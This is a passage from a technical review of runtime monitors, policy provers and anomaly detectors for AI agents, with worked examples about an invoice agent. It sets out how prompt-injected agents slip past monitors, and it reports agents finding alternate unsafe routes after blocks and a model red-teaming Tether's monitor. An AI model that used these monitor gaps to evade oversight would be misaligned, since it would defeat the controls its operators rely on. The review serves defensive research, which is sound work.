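recall ≤ Cₙ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on.

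If attacks on the wholesaler's invoice agent follow four patterns, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, two rules can catch at most 80% of them. If the wholesaler switches to a model on which the attacks follow twenty equally common patterns, two rules can catch at most 10%, and reaching 80% would take 16. More training data would not raise the 10% limit, because it depends only on how the attacks are distributed. The entropy of the attack distribution rises from 1.36 bits to 4.32 with the switch.

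Zhang turns this into a test for companies choosing a monitor. They collect at least 50 attack traces on the new model, group them into patterns and calculate the entropy. If the entropy is below 0.5 bits, Zhang predicts that fixed rules will catch more than half of the attacks. If it is above 2 bits, Zhang predicts that they will catch fewer than 20% and recommends a probabilistic monitor instead.

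### Problems with the argument

The bound on Cₙ follows from its assumptions, but its claimed link to entropy is less well supported. Zhang states that when entropy is below one bit, Cₙ must be above one half. The published proof divides the patterns into the n most common and the rest, and treats this division as a coin that lands heads with probability Cₙ. The entropy of the patterns is at least that of the coin, so if the patterns have less than one bit, the coin does too. But an entropy below one bit rules out only a fair coin. A coin that lands heads 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the proof does not rule out a Cₙ of 0.1.

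The conclusion is still true, and a short argument proves it. Entropy is the weighted average of log₂(1/pᵢ) over all patterns. Since p₁ is the largest probability, none of these values is smaller than log₂(1/p₁), and neither is their average. Therefore H ≥ log₂(1/p₁), which rearranges to

p₁ ≥ 2^(−H).

If H is below 1, the most common pattern alone accounts for more than half of the attacks.

Entropy below one bit guarantees that some rule could catch more than half of the attacks, but not that the company's existing rules will. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both have entropy below one bit, yet the monitor caught only 31% of attacks on Llama and 25% on Haiku.

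High entropy doesn't guarantee low coverage either. If one pattern accounts for 75% of attacks and 32 rare patterns share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.06 bits. Fixed rules would fail Zhang's test, even though a single rule could catch three quarters of the attacks. A company that has already grouped its sample into patterns would do better to add up the probabilities of the most common ones.

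For all six models outside the Gemini family, the ceiling accounted for less than half of the monitor's shortfall from 100% recall. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the ceiling allowed 79% recall, 54 points more than the monitor achieved. Zhang attributes such gaps to the two rules that were switched off and to a mismatch between GPT-4o mini's attack patterns and those of the other models.

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are inconsistent. The monitor missed 135 attacks, of which 54 fell into seven groups of six to nine similar attacks and 81 were too dissimilar to group. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits equals log₂ 7, the value for seven equal groups, so the calculation appears to have left out the 81 ungrouped attacks. Counting each of those as its own pattern gives about 5.9 bits. The reported ceiling of 27% doesn't fit these groups either, since seven rules, one per group, would cover 40% of the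 missed attacks.

Zhang also mined new rules from Gemini 2.5 Flash's own attack traces, but recall did not improve. Zhang presents this as confirmation of the 27% bound, but recall was 6%, 21 points below that bound. Something else must have held the new rules back, possibly the limit on false positives.

The measured patterns also seem to differ from the ones in the theorem. Zhang reports that a single pattern accounts for about 96% of attacks at GPT-4o mini's level of entropy. The theorem implies that a monitor has a recall of at least 96% if it covers this pattern and at most 4% if it doesn't, but the observed recall was 69%. This is probably because Zhang grouped attacks by the set of tools they used, while the rules also depend on the order of the calls, so a rule can catch some attacks in a group and miss others. Zhang also describes extracting the patterns from attacks that the monitor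 had missed, while the theorem is about all attacks. The table therefore shows an association between varied attacks and low recall, but it doesn't test the theorem.

The 81 ungrouped attacks are better evidence against lists of bad sequences than the entropy figures are. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next case will show a new pattern as the share of the sample whose patterns appeared only once. Here that share is 81 of 135, or 60%. If future attacks resemble those the monitor missed, even a list with a rule for every pattern in the sample would miss most of them.

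### Rules that limit outcomes

Zhang applies the bound to every fixed pattern-matching method, including lists of permitted behaviour. But the proof requires each rule to detect only one pattern, and a rule such as "pay only approved recipients" can detect many. In the invoice example, the bound would limit a single rule to catching 5% of attacks, but if all twenty attack patterns end with a payment to an unapproved account, this rule catches every attack, regardless of how the agent arrived at the payment.

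Network security has long used the same distinction. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) contrasts signatures, which describe known attacks, with specifications, which describe legitimate behaviour. Signatures identify known attacks accurately but are ineffective against new ones. A specification can detect a new attack because the attack departs from what is allowed, but detailed specifications take time to write. Specifications are also weaker against attacks that use only permitted steps. For example, someone searching a network for active addresses may send only valid packets, and the evidence is then an unusual number of unanswered packets.

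For AI agents, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, provide a direct counterexample to the broad version of the bound, using the same simulated bank. Their system uses a language model to translate a written policy into rules, then checks every tool call against those rules with ordinary code. It produced three rules for the bank:

- The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history.
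- A new password must come from the account holder.
- The agent may change something only if the user has asked for a change.

Seven of the benchmark's nine attack goals for the bank depend on who receives a payment. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that the number of rules a monitor needs grows with the number of underlying questions, such as who gets paid, and not with the number of ways to carry out an attack. When the agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the three rules and in none of 288 runs with them. The agent still attempted the attacker's action in 122 of those runs, and the system blocked it every time. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, the same rules reduced the success rate from 44.1% to zero.

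Those results still depend on which attacks the agents happened to try. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that dependence. In its system, a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside text. The policy specifies the permitted sequences of tool calls and the values they may contain. For a request to refund last week's payment, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to a sender on that list and only for the matching amount.

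The researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They tested 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, with policies written by two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, depending on the model. This figure doesn't depend on how often an attacker would choose each sequence. With a policy, the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 user tasks than without one.

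In most of the remaining cases, the harm was in the meaning of text the agent was allowed to write, such as the body of a message. Tiffany and colleagues also tested longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, with attacks that misused tools the task required. The policies ruled out only 62% to 85% of these attacks.

### When the specification is wrong

A rule about outcomes can cover sequences that nobody has seen before, but it cannot stop a harmful outcome that it permits. In 8 of the 288 Gemma runs and 11 of the 140 Llama runs in the tests by Yu and colleagues, the agent followed an injected instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker, but the Llama agent still sent $41,250 that the user had not asked it to send.

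Rules that are too strict block legitimate work. Without an attack, the three banking rules lowered the share of tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%, although there were so few tasks that the difference could be due to chance. Similar rules for a simulated Slack workspace lowered the share from 90.5% to 14.3%. Tasks there often involve people, channels and links that the agent finds by reading messages, but the rules permit only those that the user has named.

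*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a similar trade-off in recorded runs. Five broad rules against unapproved risky actions, such as payments and deletions, flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks across 22 models, whereas the mined rules' recall had fallen close to zero on Gemini. But in GPT-4o's banking runs, the broad rules also flagged 79% of harmless cases, because the runs contained no record of approvals and paying people is a normal part of banking. Narrowing the payment rule to unknown recipients reduced its false positive rate from 44% to 24% and its recall from 79% to 70%. The narrower rule needs a trustworthy source for its list of known recipients, since an attacker may be able to influence text elsewhere in the trace.

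Translating a policy into rules can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating the user, so no conversation could get past that step. To measure how common such errors are, the researchers switched off their system's automatic checks on new rules. Without those checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 rules for a shop could never work as intended.

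Those checks find rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that are weaker than the written policy. In a simulated travel agency, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested that event. The compiled rule required only that the user had requested some change, so when a user asked the agent to send an email, the system also let it create an event that an attacker had requested.

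## Permission policies checked by proof

The monitors described so far act while an agent is running, but a company can also check an agent's permissions before it starts. Tests of a permission policy cover only the requests someone thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every request the policy's language can express.

OpenShell, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited access to files and networks. A program outside each sandbox compares the agent's requests with a policy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software's policy prover can either prove that a policy's permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identify a specific action that exceeds it.

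### A query about the invoice agent

The prover turns each policy into a logical formula about a single request, x. In *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design note for the prover, x has six variables: the program making the request, the host, the port, the network layer, the method (such as GET for reading or POST for submitting) and the path on the host. To compare a proposed policy with the most that the security team will accept, a solver looks for a request that satisfies

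Candidate(x) ∧ ¬Maximum(x).

Suppose the invoice agent's bank accepts three kinds of request. A GET to a path beginning with /statements/ reads the account. A POST to /payments/drafts/ prepares a payment for a manager to release, and a POST to /payments/send/ moves the money. The program, host, port and layer are the same throughout, so the formulas can omit them. The security team has approved this maximum:

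Maximum(x) = (GET ∧ path begins /statements/) ∨ (POST ∧ path begins /payments/drafts/).

The agent can currently only read statements. It needs to prepare payments, so it proposes a policy that also allows a POST to any path beginning with /payments/. The solver returns a counterexample, a POST to /payments/send/, which the proposed policy allows and the maximum policy forbids. The proposed policy would let the agent pay suppliers without the manager.

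The agent then narrows its proposal to paths beginning with /payments/drafts/december/. The new candidate allows only GET requests for statements and POST requests to paths in the December folder. The maximum allows both, since every path in that folder also begins with /payments/drafts/. The solver therefore reports that no request satisfies both halves of the query, a result that covers infinitely many possible paths.

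The same query can show what a change would add if the agent's current policy replaces the maximum. The OpenShell developer zredlined proposed both uses in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (2026). A solver can also check a policy against a general requirement. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), the requirement is that nobody can run privileged work in production without either approval or administrator status. The solver found a request for such work that had neither but was still allowed, because the policy's first rule admitted privileged work without checking for approval.

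None of the six variables in OpenShell's query represents an amount of money or an earlier event. If the maximum allowed the agent to send payments, it would allow each of the three €4,000 payments. The proof would be correct but would not address the company's approval rule.

### Approving changes automatically

A prover can reduce the number of changes that people have to review. When OpenShell denies a request, the agent can propose a new rule that would allow it. In NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a developer reviews every proposal and approves the rule itself, with the agent's stated reasons only as supporting context. A draft extension by zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, lets operators switch on automatic approval. The prover asks four questions about each proposal:

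- Would the agent reach a range of internal addresses from which cloud services hand out credentials?
- Could a program whose traffic OpenShell cannot inspect reach a host for which the agent has credentials?
- Would a program gain access with credentials to a host it could not reach that way before?
- Where it already had such access, would it gain a new method, such as writing as well as reading?

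The system approves the change in about a second if every answer is no, and otherwise sends it to a human. In a demonstration, an agent requested permission to read a public file on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the system approved the request automatically. The agent then requested permission to write a file to a GitHub repository. The prover reported new access with credentials, so the system held the request until the demonstration script approved it in place of a human.

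The four questions cover what the agent could reach but not what it has already read, so a new destination that needs no credentials would pass even if the agent had just opened a confidential file. To catch that, a monitor has to track where data has been.

### Labels that follow data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) adds this memory to a monitor for agents that work through the command line. Tether labels every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order of confidentiality. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a Public status report to GitHub but not the company's server inventory, which is Sensitive.

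| Step | Command | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | allowed |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | allowed |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | denied |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a policy that checks each command in isolation must treat them alike. Tether distinguishes them because step 2 changed the report's label. Copying the inventory through several temporary files first would not change the result, because each copy inherits the label.

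Tether also labels the agent's context, meaning the text that the language model has in front of it. If T is the context's label, L(r) is the label of file r, and ⊔ gives the higher of two labels, the main rules are:

- When the agent reads r, T becomes T ⊔ L(r).
- When the agent writes to r, L(r) becomes L(r) ⊔ T.
- When the agent copies file s to file d, L(d) becomes L(s), combined with a label for the folder that d is in, and T stays the same.

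An agent that has read a Sensitive file therefore passes that label to everything it writes afterwards, but one that has copied the file without reading it can still send public material. Labels also have a second part, Trusted or Untrusted, which the study's policy uses, for example, to deny administrator rights to an agent that has read untrusted data.

Before applying these rules, Tether has to determine what a command does. The command's text may reveal little, since a single line can start a long script. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds its network requests at a proxy, and records its system calls (requests to the operating system). It translates this record into a short list of actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent; otherwise, it discards them.

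System calls show which files a program opened, but not what it did with their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a real transfer but causes some false alarms.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved several facts about every policy in the language. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot override a denial by an existing rule, and the order of the rules does not affect the verdict.

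They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that if an agent's context starts at Sensitive or below, it never rises to Secret. The proof is by induction on the steps of the trace. Only two actions can raise the context's label: reading a resource and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both if the data's label is above Sensitive. So a context at or below Sensitive stays there after each step, and the statement holds for traces of any length. The full theorem also rules out indirect routes, so data labeled Secret at the start cannot enter the context later through a copy.

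A language model can write such proofs without weakening the guarantee, because Lean checks each step. However, the proofs start from the list of actions and do not show that Tether derives that list correctly from the system calls. This translation serves as a labeler, and if it misses an action, a file could end up with too low a label.

The researchers tested this part by fuzzing, or running a program on many randomly generated inputs. They generated file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried them out through randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's labels and verdicts with the correct ones. They also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor on ten tasks, using only actions that Tether is meant to cover. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers repaired the gaps it exposed. These tests increase confidence in the translation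 but, unlike the proofs, give no guarantee about untested cases.

### Tether against a language-model monitor

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

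| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: recall | False positive rate | LinuxArena: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts because it judged commands by their text, and it applied the policy's list of permitted hosts inconsistently. But on LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy nearly matched Tether's recall and raised about a third as many false alarms.

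The comparison covers only sessions in which Tether could trace every action and had rules for it, so the 100% figure does not apply to attacks in general. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so its error rates could be higher on unfamiliar work. They did not use the attackers' goals to configure it for particular tasks.

Tether's false positive rate was 4.7%. Of its 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task had not requested, such as edits made while installing software. A company might want to know about those changes. Another 17 occurred because Tether treats file reads cautiously. A search across a whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

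### Why one trace cannot show that a secret is safe

Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent when it will be paid. The agent looks up the wholesaler's confidential bank balance, then answers "Friday" if the balance is above €50,000 and "next month" if it is not. Neither answer mentions the balance, and either would be harmless if the agent had never looked it up. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs that are identical except for the balance.

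Computer scientists express this kind of secrecy as non-interference. For every pair of runs t and t′,

if public_in(t) = public_in(t′), then public_out(t) = public_out(t′).

Here the public inputs and outputs are the ones an outsider is allowed to know. If the supplier asks the same question in two runs, it must receive the same answer in both, whatever the balance. If a language model chooses its words partly at random, the requirement must instead be stated as a comparison of the probabilities of the possible answers.

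Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider analysed such requirements in 2010 and called them hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces rather than of a single trace. A set containing only the "Friday" run or only the "next month" run satisfies non-interference, but the set containing both violates it.

Information-flow tracking replaces the hyperproperty with a property of a single trace. Data labeled above Public cannot leave the company, and neither can anything the agent writes after reading such data. A monitor can enforce this by blocking messages. Once the agent reads the balance, its context becomes Sensitive, so Tether blocks both answers.

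The substitute is sometimes too strict. If the agent read the balance but would have answered "Friday" regardless, its answer would reveal nothing about the balance, yet Tether would still block it. The substitute can also be too lenient, because labels follow only data that moves, and the absence of an action can convey information too. Sistla and colleagues therefore do not claim that Tether guarantees non-interference.

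### From a valid proof to a safe agent

A valid proof can still be about the wrong requirement or the wrong system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that this is likely when a language model writes the specification, the model of the system and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and benefits if customers believe specification needs experts, but their main evidence comes from other researchers' benchmarks.

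In one example, a deliberately incorrect calculation starts from 3ˣ = 5 and gets 3ˣ⁺² = 51 instead of 45. When a language model translated this step into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

Security policies can also satisfy a specification in unhelpful ways. A policy that denied every action would satisfy all seven statements proved about Tether's policy, since each only limits what the agent may do. Tests on harmless sessions are therefore necessary to check that the agent can still work. The theorem about secrets also depends on the labels that people assign at the start, so it does not cover a file of customer passwords that nobody labeled Secret.

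The model of the environment can be wrong too. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude returned essentially the version of Raft in the original paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. Similarly, the query about the invoice agent relies on a draft payment staying a draft until the manager releases it. If the bank began to send drafts automatically after an hour, the solver would still give the same answer, and the agent could pay suppliers without approval.

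Other gaps arise where a monitor cannot follow the data. Tether does not yet track what happens inside databases or in programs that keep running in the background. Sistla and colleagues tested a stricter policy that prohibits all database access and background programs. It could intercept another 36.3% of sessions on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. But an agent whose job is to maintain a database could not do that job under this policy.

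An agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take, for example by inserting malicious code into a file its task requires it to edit. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions required a language model to inspect the content. They suggest pairing Tether with a classifier for such cases, but Tether's guarantees would then depend on the classifier being right.

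### Translating policies into logic

Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a solver can use them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic review of formal methods for language-model agents, calls specification the bottleneck. It cites a benchmark on which language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

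Checking that a translation is well formed finds few of these errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning.

Bayless and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method behind Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's policy, achieved more than 99% soundness. That is much higher than the PDDL figure, which is the share of all translations that are correct, but soundness measures how rarely the system declares an invalid statement valid. A system can score well on soundness by giving no verdict when it is unsure, even if it is unsure often. Amazon's method also lets people help translate the policy, whereas the PDDL benchmark tests the model's own translations.

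Redundant translation, in which the system translates the same sentence several times and accepts the result only if the versions are logically equivalent, helps achieve high soundness. Two formulas A and B are equivalent if neither A ∧ ¬B nor B ∧ ¬A has a solution, so the solver can compare them with the same kind of query it uses to compare two permission policies. For example, one translation of the wholesaler's rule might require approval for payments above €5,000, and another for payments of €5,000 or more. The solver would return an unapproved payment of exactly €5,000 as a case where they differ.

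An example with invented numbers shows how much it can help to require independent translations to agree. Suppose a translator is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong formulas, so that it produces each one 3.5% of the time. Three independent translations will all be right in 2.7% of cases (0.3³) and all make the same error in about 0.09% (20 × 0.035³). If the system accepts a translation only when all three agree, about 97% of the accepted translations are correct, but it accepts fewer than 3% of sentences.

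The result depends on the translations making different mistakes. If half of all errors are the same mistake, three translations will agree on that mistake in 4.3% of cases (0.35³), more often than they agree on the right answer. Fewer than four in ten accepted translations would then be correct. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern because every specially trained translation model tested in the study that produced the 3ˣ = 5 example made the same kind of silent correction.

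Agreement between translations also cannot reveal a fault in the original sentence, such as a €5,000 limit that the agent can avoid by splitting a payment.

### Safe actions and completed tasks

Even a correct rule that blocks the right actions may not produce a useful agent. Dantas and colleagues report that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents, leaving about a third. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

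The "verifier tax" is the loss of completed tasks that can accompany enforcement. The relevant measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. After a block, the agents often found another unsafe route to the same goal.

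The evidence that blocking calls generally lowers task completion is thin, since it comes from that one study. Agents completed slightly more retail and airline tasks with Agent-C, which also blocks calls that break its rules, than without it. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating, meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. When they repeated their search, they found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed.

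## Statistical models of an agent's actions

An agent can reach a harmful outcome through steps that are harmless on their own. For example, a household robot might turn on a stove and then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel. A fire becomes likely only if the robot stays away too long with the stove on. A formal monitor can report that the robot has exceeded a ten-minute limit, while a statistical model can use records of the robot's past behaviour to estimate beforehand how likely it is to exceed that limit.

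*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A person defines the unsafe outcome exactly, and the system learns from recorded traces how often each situation leads to it. The 65.37% reduction in unsafe household actions that Dantas and colleagues cite comes from a test of this system.

### A Markov chain for the invoice agent

A Markov chain is a set of states, together with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in one step. In ProbGuard, a state is a combination of true-or-false facts chosen by a domain expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard estimates the probabilities by counting moves between states in recorded traces. In the stove example, the traces contain 184 steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off". The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability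 of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

A simple chain for the wholesaler's invoice agent could have three states:

- Unchanged: the supplier's account number in the register is the one that staff entered.
- Changed: the agent has replaced the number, and nobody has checked the new one.
- Unsafe: the agent has paid money into the unchecked account.

A session can also end safely from either of the first two states. Suppose that past sessions give these probabilities for the next step:

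| Current state | Stays the same | Moves to a riskier state | Session ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 2% (to changed) | 18% |
| Changed | 50% | 15% (to unsafe) | 35% |

The risk from a state is the average of the risks from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The unsafe state has a risk of 1 and a safe ending has a risk of 0. Therefore

risk(changed) = 0.50 · risk(changed) + 0.15 · 1, which gives 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%, and

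risk(unchanged) = 0.80 · risk(unchanged) + 0.02 · 0.30, which gives 0.006 / 0.20 = 3%.

When the agent replaces the account number, the risk rises from 3% to 30%. If the company has set its alarm at 20%, staff get a warning before any money moves. ProbGuard instead expresses the threshold as a minimum chance of remaining safe, which would be 80% here.

A rule that permits payments only to accounts in the register would raise no alarm, because the new number is in the register. A rule against changing account numbers would prevent the payment, but would also stop the agent from recording a supplier's genuine move to another bank.

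*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies the same mathematics to more general states, which record what data an agent has accessed, what tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. In its experiments, every agent eventually committed a violation if nobody intervened. But long-run risk can be a poor guide, because it is 100% in any finite chain where a violation stays possible from every state. A monitor for an agent that runs indefinitely therefore needs to estimate the risk within a fixed number of steps, such as the next five.

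### Driving and household tests

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system with no language model. The same method applies because ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats running out of time as reaching the unsafe state.

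The researchers learned each chain from 30 simulated drives per scenario. They then measured how long before the violation the alarm went off in seven scenarios that ended in one. When the alarm was set to trigger below a 30% chance of remaining safe, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios, with a median of 6.22. Three of the seven averages were under a second. The shortest warning would have been useless, since each calculation took about 0.1 seconds.

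At that threshold, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives. It raised them on 75% of safe drives at a 50% threshold and on all of them at 70%. The study's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, also came at 70%. It is not good evidence that ProbGuard can predict collisions, because an alarm that goes off on every drive will also go off long before a collision.

ProbGuard generally warned earlier than REDriver, an older system that measures how close a car's readings are to breaking a rule. But REDriver at its strictest setting warned about as early as ProbGuard at the 30% threshold. It was earlier in three scenarios, later in two and simultaneous in two. Wang and colleagues do not report REDriver's false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which system predicts better.

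The household tests used an agent running on GPT-4o mini in a simulated home. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt when the predicted risk was too high. The warning included the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

| Response | Minimum chance of remaining safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
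| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it completed only a tenth of its tasks. Warning the agent at 90% led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 50%. After a warning, the agent can turn off the stove and carry on, so a false alarm disrupts the task less.

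### The guarantee and its assumptions

ProbGuard's guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, given enough traces, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces. The household models need 530 to about 100,000 for a stronger version of the guarantee. The experiments used 30 traces per model, so the guarantee does not cover the published results, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

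The figure of 185 matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error in estimating one probability from n independent traces:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln 40 / 0.02 ≈ 184.4.

With 30 traces, the same inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within about 25 percentage points of the true risk. Even a 10-point margin is wide when harm is rare, since an estimated risk of 3% could mean a true risk of 13%.

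A small set of traces may also contain no examples of a rare harm. Without a monitor, the household agent was unsafe in 41% of runs, so 30 traces would include about 12 unsafe runs. But if the invoice agent pays an unchecked account once in 10,000 sessions, 30 traces will almost certainly include no such payment. To avoid estimating a probability of zero, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every possible move. Suppose the traces contain 30 steps from the "changed" state, none leading to a bad payment, and three moves are possible. The estimate is then (0 + 1) / (30 + 3), or about 3%, which comes entirely from the added counts.

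The guarantee also relies on the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current state and not on how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption the main threat to their results. In the invoice example, the manager may have asked for half of the account changes, with a risk of 2%, while unverified emails prompted the other half, with a risk of 58%. The chain assigns a 30% risk to both. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but separating the two cases requires adding another fact to the state, such as whether the manager asked for the change.

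Finally, the recorded traces have to resemble the agent's current behaviour. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it. If the company switches to another model, or an attacker starts sending the agent false bank details, the old probabilities may no longer apply.

### Learning from normal sequences

ProbGuard can predict only harms that someone has defined, whereas anomaly detectors trained only on normal sessions can, in principle, catch harms that nobody anticipated.

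Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal sequences of agent steps. A sentence encoder first turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The network then does three things:

1. It reads the embeddings in order and compresses the sequence into 128 numbers.
2. It compresses the description of the task into another 128 numbers. A large distance between the two lists suggests that the steps don't suit the task.
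3. It tries to rebuild the steps from the compressed sequence. Because it has practised only on normal sequences, a large error suggests an unusual structure.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

L = L_match + 0.5 · L_rebuild.

The first term falls when each task is closer to its own sequence than to other tasks' sequences. The second term falls when the network rebuilds sequences more accurately.

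Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps and applied standard anomaly detectors, which reached an F1 of at most 0.69. In an average of ten steps, one odd step has a tenth of the weight. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so paying before approval looks the same as paying after it.

To create anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three inappropriate steps into normal sequences. In one, an agent dealing with a phone contract also searches for new apps to download. Advani also gave the sequences to language-model judges:

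| Detector | F1 | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 557 ms |

Trajectory Guard's overall score of 0.92 combines 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. Trajectory Guard was much faster than the three judges and nearly as accurate as the best of them, though all three judges are now old models. Its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 5%, which is too high for a system where violations are rare unless something else filters the alarms.

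The inserted steps were also odd but not necessarily harmful. GPT-5 generated both the test anomalies and those that Advani used to set the alarm threshold, so the detector may work best on the kinds of anomalies that GPT-5 generates. Advani acknowledges this risk of circularity.

Two outside datasets partly address this. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 attacks from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures by teams of agents. But Advani's test sets from these sources contained no normal sequences, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may have flagged some sequences because the type of data was unfamiliar.

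The network also did worse on longer sequences, because it has to fit every sequence into 128 numbers, whatever its length. F1 fell from 0.96 for sequences of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

Training on labelled errors can help a detector locate the step that went wrong. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on about 60,000 sequences, half of them with a deliberate error. The model reached an F1 of about 82% and identified the exact faulty step 54% of the time, compared with less than 10% for models of similar size without this training. But this approach requires examples of errors, which detectors trained only on normal behaviour are designed to work without.

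### Profiles from tool-call records

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a human-readable profile of an agent's normal behaviour. Building the profile requires only the inputs, outputs and order of the agent's tool calls, which a company can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools. One example is a clinic agent that looks up symptom keywords, finds the departments that treat those symptoms, and fetches each department's checklist for patients.

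TraceAegis first learns the normal order. It gives each tool a level based on how early the tool appears in past traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level. TraceAegis then splits a visit to both departments into two shorter units:

- keywords → departments → orthopaedics
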